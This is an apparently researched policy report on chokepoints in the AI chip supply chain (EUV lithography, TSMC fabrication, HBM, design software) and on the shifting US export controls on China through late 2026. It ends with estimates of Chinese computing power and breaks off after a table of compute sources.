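# Chip supply chokepoints and lasting national dominance in AI

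## What are the chokepoints, and how could they give one country lasting dominance?

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips. Few companies can design these chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them, and most of those companies have their headquarters in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. The supply chain therefore has chokepoints, which are steps with so few suppliers that whoever controls those suppliers can cut off everyone downstream.

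The US government began to use these chokepoints against China's AI industry in October 2022. It uses export controls, which require a government licence to send a product, software or know-how to certain places or users. The policy has shifted several times since. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, opened that class of chip to case-by-case review.

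Export controls can serve modest aims, such as slowing a rival's weapons programmes for a few years. A more ambitious idea is that they could give the United States, alone or with its allies, a lead in AI that China cannot close.

### What is inside an AI chip

Nvidia's Blackwell, loosely called a chip, is a package containing several pieces of silicon, or dies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI. Two large logic dies do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply data fast enough to keep up. Both sit on an interposer, a silicon base whose dense copper wiring carries thousands of signals between memory and logic.

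Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents so that different chips can be compared. A chip's value in this unit is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only rated speed. Memory, networking and software can keep a working system well below that speed, and Epoch AI thinks that chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, lose more of their rated speed than Nvidia's do because their software is immature.

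### Design

Work on a chip starts in software. A flagship chip holds 50 to 200 billion transistors, and a manufacturer may impose more than 25,000 layout rules for its most advanced processes. Engineers therefore rely on electronic design automation (EDA) programs to place the circuits, wire them together and check the result. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that three companies hold over 85% of this market: Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and Siemens EDA, the German-owned successor to Mentor Graphics of Oregon. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) gives their 2024 shares as 31%, 30% and 13%, a total of 74%. Synopsys's 2025 purchase of Ansys, a simulation company, probably explains part of the gap.

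Market shares for individual tools show why entry is difficult better than the totals do. Siemens's Calibre has more than 85% of the market for checking finished layouts, and the big manufacturers accept only designs that have passed it. A newcomer would therefore have to persuade manufacturers as well as designers to use its tool. Replacing one tool also means rerunning every later stage, and an error that reaches silicon costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months. Mentor Graphics, once the largest firm in the business, tried to rewrite its whole suite around 1990, delivered it years late, and fell permanently to third place.

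American law applies to all three suppliers, including the German-owned one. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told them to stop selling to China without a licence. The restriction worked at once, but the department later withdrew it as part of a deal. TrendForce reported that in return China was to speed up export approvals for critical minerals, which it could also withhold.

The next chokepoint is chip design. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for five large designers. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Much of Nvidia's hold on the market comes from CUDA, the mature software that programmers use to run code on its chips. A rich enough customer can still do without Nvidia. Google held more compute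 than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on TPUs it designed itself. Doing without American designers is harder, since they account for about 97% of the compute in Voronoi's count.

### Lithography

A finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry builds up each chip in layers, and for each layer it prints a pattern on a silicon wafer with light. This printing is lithography. ASML's *Strategic report*, from the Dutch company that dominates the business, gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

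CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25 for a single exposure.

Two kinds of machine matter for AI chips. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm) and a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33. With these numbers, the formula gives a minimum of about 36 nm for immersion DUV and 10 nm for EUV.

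A chipmaker without EUV can get below the DUV floor by multipatterning, or printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts the practical limit of this method at the 7 nm process node. A process node is a generation of chipmaking. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, but the number no longer measures any part of the chip, so transistor density is a better guide. According to Epoch AI, the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million transistors in a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry.

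Multipatterning costs money because it ties up machines for more passes, and each pass adds another chance of misalignment or dirt, which lowers yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and yield equals e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. If D is 0.1, a die of 8 cm², close to the largest that a machine can print, works 45% of the time, and a die half that size works 67% of the time. If D rises to 0.3, those figures fall to 9% and 30%. More defects therefore reduce yield by a larger proportion on big dies, which AI chips use. This is probably why Huawei cut the logic dies in its newest chip from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm².

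ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts its share of immersion DUV at 98.7%. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) puts its share of all lithography in 2024 at about 94%, with Nikon and Canon of Japan sharing the rest.

The unusual design of EUV machines explains ASML's monopoly on them. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. The machine has over 100,000 parts. ASML makes only about 15% of them, and some of its suppliers are chokepoints too. Trumpf, a German company, supplies the lasers. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. The mirrors come from Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, in which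 ASML holds a 24.9% stake and which works on EUV for nobody else. ASML tells its investors that if Zeiss stopped deliveries for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

A competitor with a working machine would still lack ASML's data. ASML improves each generation of machines with measurements from customers' factories, where its machines process millions of wafers. Foundries also dislike mixing brands, because small calibration differences between two makers' machines misalign a chip's layers. The global industry took 23 years to go from starting commercial EUV development in 1997 to mass production in 2020. Based on that history, AI Futures Project's initial estimate for commercial-scale Chinese EUV is the late 2030s. Dutch and American law both require licences for EUV exports, and no EUV machine has ever reached China.

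### Fabrication

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes Nvidia's logic dies. Counterpoint Research estimates that TSMC had 75% of world foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 6% and SMIC with 5%. The estimate looks sound because Counterpoint's figure for the previous quarter, 73%, nearly matches the TrendForce figure reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share of AI chips must be even higher, because these totals include companies such as UMC and GlobalFoundries that gave up on the most advanced processes years ago.

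In principle, TSMC has substitutes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. But releasing a chip is much easier than making millions of them at a good yield. Samsung's share of the foundry market has slipped since then, and Counterpoint still regards its 2 nm yield as the main obstacle to winning orders. TSMC's customers also seem to doubt that its rivals can replace it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC become more explicit about its bargaining power in October.

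The substitutes make little difference for China because Intel is based in the United States and Samsung in South Korea, a US ally, and both also depend on ASML. SMIC is the one large foundry outside the United States and its partners, and it makes chips without EUV lithography.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and wiring them together vertically. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* lists three HBM suppliers for the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix with 50% and Samsung with 33%, both South Korean, and the American company Micron with 18%. Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so market shares can change fast.

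Breaking into the HBM market takes longer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in that same year but is still not in the HBM ranking. Stacking the memory chips is the hard part, and Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the best. Even so, CXMT's existing DRAM business puts it much closer to catching up in HBM than any Chinese firm is in lithography.

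Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on the interposer. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS. Counterpoint gives no separate share for packaging, but it lists growing CoWoS capacity as one reason TSMC's foundry share is rising. The difficulty is mostly economic, because one bad joint can waste all the finished logic dies and costly memory in the package. TSMC plans to increase package size from about 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Intel and specialist packaging companies offer alternatives, so TSMC's monopoly is weaker in packaging than in the foundry business.

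Finally, contract manufacturers mount the packages in servers and racks; one common Nvidia rack connects 72 packages. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta compete for this work with American ones such as Supermicro, and none is indispensable. Most of the racks end up with a few buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Nearly every stage of this chain is now short of capacity, especially memory. The shortage lowers the cost of controls to suppliers, because a supplier that loses a Chinese customer can usually sell the same output to someone else, which it could not do in a glut.

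### What turns a bottleneck into a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the standard account of how states exploit such positions. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their leading example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After 2001 the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. To exploit a hub, a state needs both jurisdiction over it and institutions capable of using it. Many countries host important companies but have no agency that could use them against other states.

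Chips fit this account with one important difference. SWIFT is valuable because other banks use it, so an excluded bank gains little by building a copy. ASML's position rests on know-how, which an excluded country can acquire with enough time and money. For chips, the time needed to replace a supplier therefore matters as much as jurisdiction. This gives four tests for a chokepoint: how concentrated the step is, whether buyers have substitutes, how long a replacement would take, and whether a government willing to act has legal reach over the suppliers. The table ranks the steps by these tests, strongest first.

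| Step | Concentration | Substitutes open to China | Time to replace | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One maker | None; DUV with multipatterning is a costly detour | Late 2030s, on AI Futures Project's base rates | Netherlands, US; Germany for optics and lasers |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, 75% of all foundry revenue | SMIC, at about half the density | Depends on lithography | Taiwan, US |
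| High-bandwidth memory | Three makers | CXMT, two generations behind | Years, probably fewer than for lithography | South Korea, US |
| Design software | Three makers, 74–85% | Local tools, mainly for older nodes | Years for the newest nodes | US |
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 65% | Huawei | Already present, three to four years behind | US |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC leads | Chinese packaging firms | Uncertain | Taiwan, US |
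| Server assembly | Many firms | Plentiful | None needed | Weak |

The order in the middle is open to dispute. Someone who cares mostly about the next two years would move memory to the top, because HBM is the bottleneck for Huawei's output in 2026. Design software could also rank higher or lower. Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, find that the United States still dominates it but is slowly losing share.

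The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain. They are awkward for Washington because the two strongest chokepoints are in the Netherlands and Taiwan, while China already has some capability of its own in software and chip design, the steps that American companies dominate.

### From chokepoints to dominance

Lasting dominance here means an AI lead that rivals cannot close by their own efforts for decades and that its holder can use to get its way. Both conditions are necessary. ASML has led lithography since it overtook Nikon and Canon in 2002, but this has not made the Netherlands a great power.

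Getting from chokepoints to dominance takes an argument with four links:

1. **Controls deny compute.** China ends up with far less computing power than it would otherwise have. Smuggling, rented foreign data centres, licensed sales and home-made chips all weaken this link.
2. **Less compute means weaker AI.** If Chinese developers can make up the shortage with better methods, or by learning from American models, the denial achieves little.
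3. **The denial lasts.** China fails to replace what it cannot buy, and the governments that control the suppliers keep the controls in place through elections, trade deals and lobbying.
4. **The lead becomes permanent.** Something turns a lead of some years into one that China cannot close even after it has the chips. AI that speeds up AI research is the usual candidate.

The conclusion that one country would gain lasting dominance requires all four links to hold. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only a 24% chance. The policy can succeed even if some links fail. If the first two hold for five years, the controls have gained five years, which is all that many of their supporters want.

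Links three and four also depend on each other, because dominance requires the lead to lock in before China finds replacements. If AI takes over most AI research within three years, the controls need to hold for only about that long, and even leaky rules might be enough, but if progress is steady over decades, they need to outlast China's entire lithography programme. People who agree on the facts about chips can therefore disagree about whether the chokepoints could be decisive, because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

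The United States does not control all the chokepoints by itself. It has the leading chip designers, two of the three design-software companies, the largest owners of compute, Micron's 18% of HBM, Intel's new 2 nm process and the Cymer light source. But it does not make complete EUV machines, and it has no foundry that could take over TSMC's volume. The US government partly makes up for this with its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. The rule can only block shipments, so it cannot make a Taiwanese company build a factory or a Korean one deliver memory. American AI companies would also be among the first to suffer if Taiwan's production stopped.

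The allied countries together hold every step in the table. Their joint dominance would be technically far more secure than dominance by the United States alone, but far harder to use, because several governments would have to agree on what to demand and share the cost of demanding it. The costs fall unevenly. ASML, for example, made 29.1% of its 2025 sales to customers in China. The allies also have little reason to want the United States to dominate alone. If it gained a lead that no other country could close, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be left behind too, and a government that expects this has less reason to keep enforcing the controls.

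## How does the United States control chips and machines made abroad?

American export controls apply to Nvidia's best chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan and many reach their buyers without passing through the United States. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS carries out through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter must work out whether the regulations cover an item and, if they do, whether it needs a licence to send the item to the intended buyer.

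### How the law reaches a foreign factory

The regulations cover anything located in the United States and anything made there, wherever it is now. An American-made etching machine in a Shanghai factory remains subject to them for as long as it exists. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods that meet either of two tests.

Under the de minimis test, a foreign product is subject to the regulations if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. At the 25% threshold, the test does not cover a $100,000 Taiwanese server with $20,000 of controlled American parts, but with $30,000 of them the server needs the same permission as an American one. For some products BIS sets the share at zero, so a single controlled part is enough.

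The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign product, even one that contains nothing American, if a factory made it directly from certain American technology or software, or with essential equipment that is itself a product of American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule could in principle cover nearly every advanced chip in the world. BIS applies it more narrowly, through separate versions for particular companies, products and destinations.

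Once the regulations cover an item, whether it needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, buyer and intended use. Advanced AI chips fall under classification 3A090. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The Entity List names companies that need a licence even for goods that others in their country can buy freely. An entry covers only the company it names, and BIS suspended a 2025 rule that would have extended entries to majority-owned affiliates.

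BIS also publishes how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it almost always refuses, while "case-by-case" review leaves officials free to decide. BIS can therefore change its policy a great deal without changing the licence requirement.

American inspectors have little power inside a Taiwanese factory, but BIS can fine a foreign company or cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software. A foundry that lost those would soon have to stop production, and few companies would risk that for one customer.

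### How Huawei lost TSMC

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to it, but TSMC did not, because it made Huawei's processors in Taiwan to Huawei's own designs, and controlled American content came to less than 25% of their value. TSMC was Huawei's most important source of chips, and for a year it could keep supplying them without a licence.

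On 15 May 2020, BIS closed this gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. It covered chips that Huawei designed if the factory used American equipment. TSMC could not make advanced chips without such equipment, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders. BIS allowed 120 days to ship chips already in production, and deliveries ended in mid-September. In August, BIS widened the rule to chips that other companies designed, since Huawei could otherwise have bought ready-made processors.

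TSMC gave up a customer that had brought in about 14% of its revenue in 2019. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, largely because its phone business collapsed. The United States did not need Taiwan's government to pass a law or agree to anything. The case is strong evidence that the United States can separate one firm from one foreign supplier within four months. The effect was less durable, as Huawei launched a phone in 2023 with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

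### From one company to the whole world

In October 2022 BIS moved from restricting exports to particular companies to restricting exports to China as a whole. The new rules required licences for advanced AI chips going to China, and for machines going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories without a licence.

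A rule on advanced chips has to define "advanced". BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that do many operations on short numbers on the same scale as chips that do fewer operations on longer ones.

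The 2022 limit was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. Chinese companies could legally buy nearly the best AI chip in the world for about seven months in 2023.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger the control. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to get the same computing power. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) describes the package as keeping the China-wide licence requirement while closing loopholes, and cites press reports that updates would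 follow at least once a year. After the rules changed, Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the lowest limit of 2,400.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to memory, requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. This covered all HBM then in production, including South Korean HBM, as earlier rules had covered logic chips made in Taiwan. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also added new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines.

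Foundries remained a weak point, because a Chinese company could order chips through a front company and lie about their purpose. TSMC-made dies turned up in Huawei's AI processors in 2024. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was a controlled AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, the bureau had approved the designer, or a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

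That same month the outgoing Biden administration issued its most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) of the most powerful closed AI models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

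### Two reversals on chips for China

The new administration first tightened controls on China. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for running trained models. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

The ban lasted three months. In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the sales. Officials gave two main reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, and that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the ban as a bargaining chip in trade talks with China. These reasons conflict, because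 the ban was a mistake from the start if selling the H20 served American security, whereas if the ban served that purpose, the administration had traded some security for something else.

After meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, President Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell, according to ABC News. In December, Trump announced H200 sales to China and said 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States, calling the payment a tariff.

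The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a rule on 15 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule moved applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products.

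Pillsbury, a law firm, lists three conditions on the sales: testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, checks by the buyer against unauthorised remote use, and a limit on shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers. The testing also gives the government a way to tax the chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but H200s that come from Taiwan for testing are imports, and Morgan Lewis notes that a new tariff applied to chips with the same performance limits.

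In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was relaxing controls on chips to preserve American technological superiority, much the same reason it had given for the controls themselves. Supporters and opponents of selling the chips to China disagree about how sales affect that superiority. Supporters expect sales to pay for American research and keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software, while opponents expect the chips to strengthen Chinese AI directly.

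| Date | Change | Strongest Nvidia chip Chinese firms could buy, with a licence if needed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limit on chips with both high TPP and fast links | H800 (from March 2023) | 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and density | H20 | 2,370 |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Weaker chips only | Below 2,370 |
| July 2025 | Licences promised for the H20 | H20 | 2,370 |
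| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200 | 15,800 |

After more than three years of controls, the legal limit on chip performance was back where it had been under the first version of the rules, and the H200 has the fast links that the H800 lacked. But the limit was much lower relative to the best chips available. The H800 matched Nvidia's fastest chip at the time in arithmetic, whereas the H200 has less than half the TPP of a Blackwell B200. Permission to sell the H200 has brought China little lately. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. Beijing's response to the offer had already limited demand.

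### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also legally use American chips by renting them in a third country. This was allowed because BIS interpreted the law's definition of an export to exclude providing computing capacity over a network. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says BIS adopted this interpretation in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, even though exporters could not legally ship them to Shanghai.

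The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule leaves most of the old definition in place and controls the movement of the chips instead. Anyone who ships or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by declining to ask.

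The threshold for significant compute is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. This can be worked out in chips:

- **H100:** 12,000,000 / 15,800 is about 760 chips.
- **B200:** at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its TPP is 36,000, so the threshold is about 330 chips.
- **B300:** this newer Blackwell does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 60,000 and a threshold of 200 chips, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

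A tenant just below the threshold could still train a model that was strong in 2024, but would be far too slow to train a frontier model today. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported that the training run for its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. On 760 of these chips, the run would take about five months.

A company might try to avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centres" together if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a single unit. This should prevent most large training runs from avoiding the rule this way, because their chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for customers is easier to split between unconnected sites, so the rule will probably restrict training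 more than everyday use.

The control also applies after a chip's first sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese firm above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster point out that the de minimis test does not remove this control, because an American chip still counts after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

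Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption could be hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model.

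A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the final user is. Sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports them. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia with little trouble, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. This makes oversight easier and gives American firms a commercial advantage. BIS has also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system.

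The rule removes some of the ways foundries can overcome the 2025 presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This gives the US government more control over chips that companies from restricted countries design themselves and order from a foundry such as TSMC.

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips survives and still applies to shipments to any destination. Without it, BIS would have much less authority over a chip shipped from Taiwan to Brazil. The administration has given up Biden's quotas for most of the world but kept the jurisdiction they relied on.

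The first effects came quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers in those countries that even existing orders would not arrive, and banks suspended loans for related projects. These reports are only weeks old, and some shipments may resume once licences are granted.

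### Why the administration tightened again

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. (A recent executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The rule itself lists the dangers as Chinese use of advanced AI for weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

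All of this was also true in January, when BIS was beginning to allow H200 sales, so politics probably explains the timing better. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over sales to Megaspeed, a company that may have passed chips to China. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress. But the scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the measure as long awaited before BIS published it.

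BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it suggests that the Commerce Department had lost some control over chip policy. The policy could shift again if different officials take charge.

### What Congress could add

Congress is close to writing some of these controls into law. In July, Chow reported that lawmakers had moved to add three measures on China to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was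 the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. As of early December, neither chamber had passed the final text.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also contains language against remote access through overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines.

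Two other bills address rented compute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access without tying the control to a shipment. Nanos and colleagues list it among the legislation still to come. The change would matter inside the United States, where, they point out, a Chinese company can legally build a data centre and use it from abroad. An export rule doesn't apply in that case because the chips never leave the country. The milder Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

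Nvidia's position shows how fast the politics has changed. In 2025, with White House support, it successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of AI Overwatch, challenged Huang for now supporting a bill that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat.

### Can a control last ten years?

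Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding the controls "in fits and starts" since 2022. Their scope has indeed grown to include memory, foundry customers, rented compute and more countries. But the limit on what China can buy directly has moved up and down, and the argument for lasting dominance also depends on that limit holding.

Even a control with a 10% chance of reversal each year has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. That chance is 60% if the yearly risk is 5%, and 11% if it is 20%. BIS loosened its policy on chip sales to China twice in the four years after October 2022, which suggests a yearly risk well above 10%, though two events under one president are a small sample. A later government can restore a control, but doing so does not bring back the chips sold in the meantime, which can go on working for years.

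The reversals have affected some controls more than others. No administration has allowed China to buy EUV machines, and the licence requirement for HBM sold separately has survived since 2024. This may be partly because the companies those controls hurt most are foreign, while the most valuable company in the chip business is American and wanted to sell its chips. Chips also suit trade negotiations, because a president can offer a slightly older model and withhold the best one. A lithography machine is less suitable, since China could use it to make chips for many years.

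Controls that BIS sets by rule are easy to change. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS relied on the 2018 act to impose the November rule without prior notice and comment. It can loosen a rule the same way, or more quietly by approving more licences. A statute is harder to undo, because repeal takes another act of Congress. The American arms embargo on China began in 1989, was written into law in 1990, and is still in force. But it has cost American industry far less than a ban on AI chips would, and the AI Overwatch ban is guaranteed for only 18 months.

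A future government would have some, but not overwhelming, public support for strict controls. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57% of Americans favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. On this record, the United States could plausibly control the best chipmaking machines for ten years. It looks unlikely to control chip sales for that long unless Congress makes the controls permanent, and even then presidents would probably retain some discretion over licences.

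## How much computing power does China have under the controls?

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, including chips they rented abroad, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so the central estimate is about 14% of the world's AI compute.

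*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI compute, or about 15 million H100-equivalents, more than five times China's total. Nvidia alone shipped 2.96 million of these in the last quarter of 2025, more than Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled and rented in all the years before.

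### Counting chips and counting work

ChinaTalk's estimate adds up four sources of supply:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

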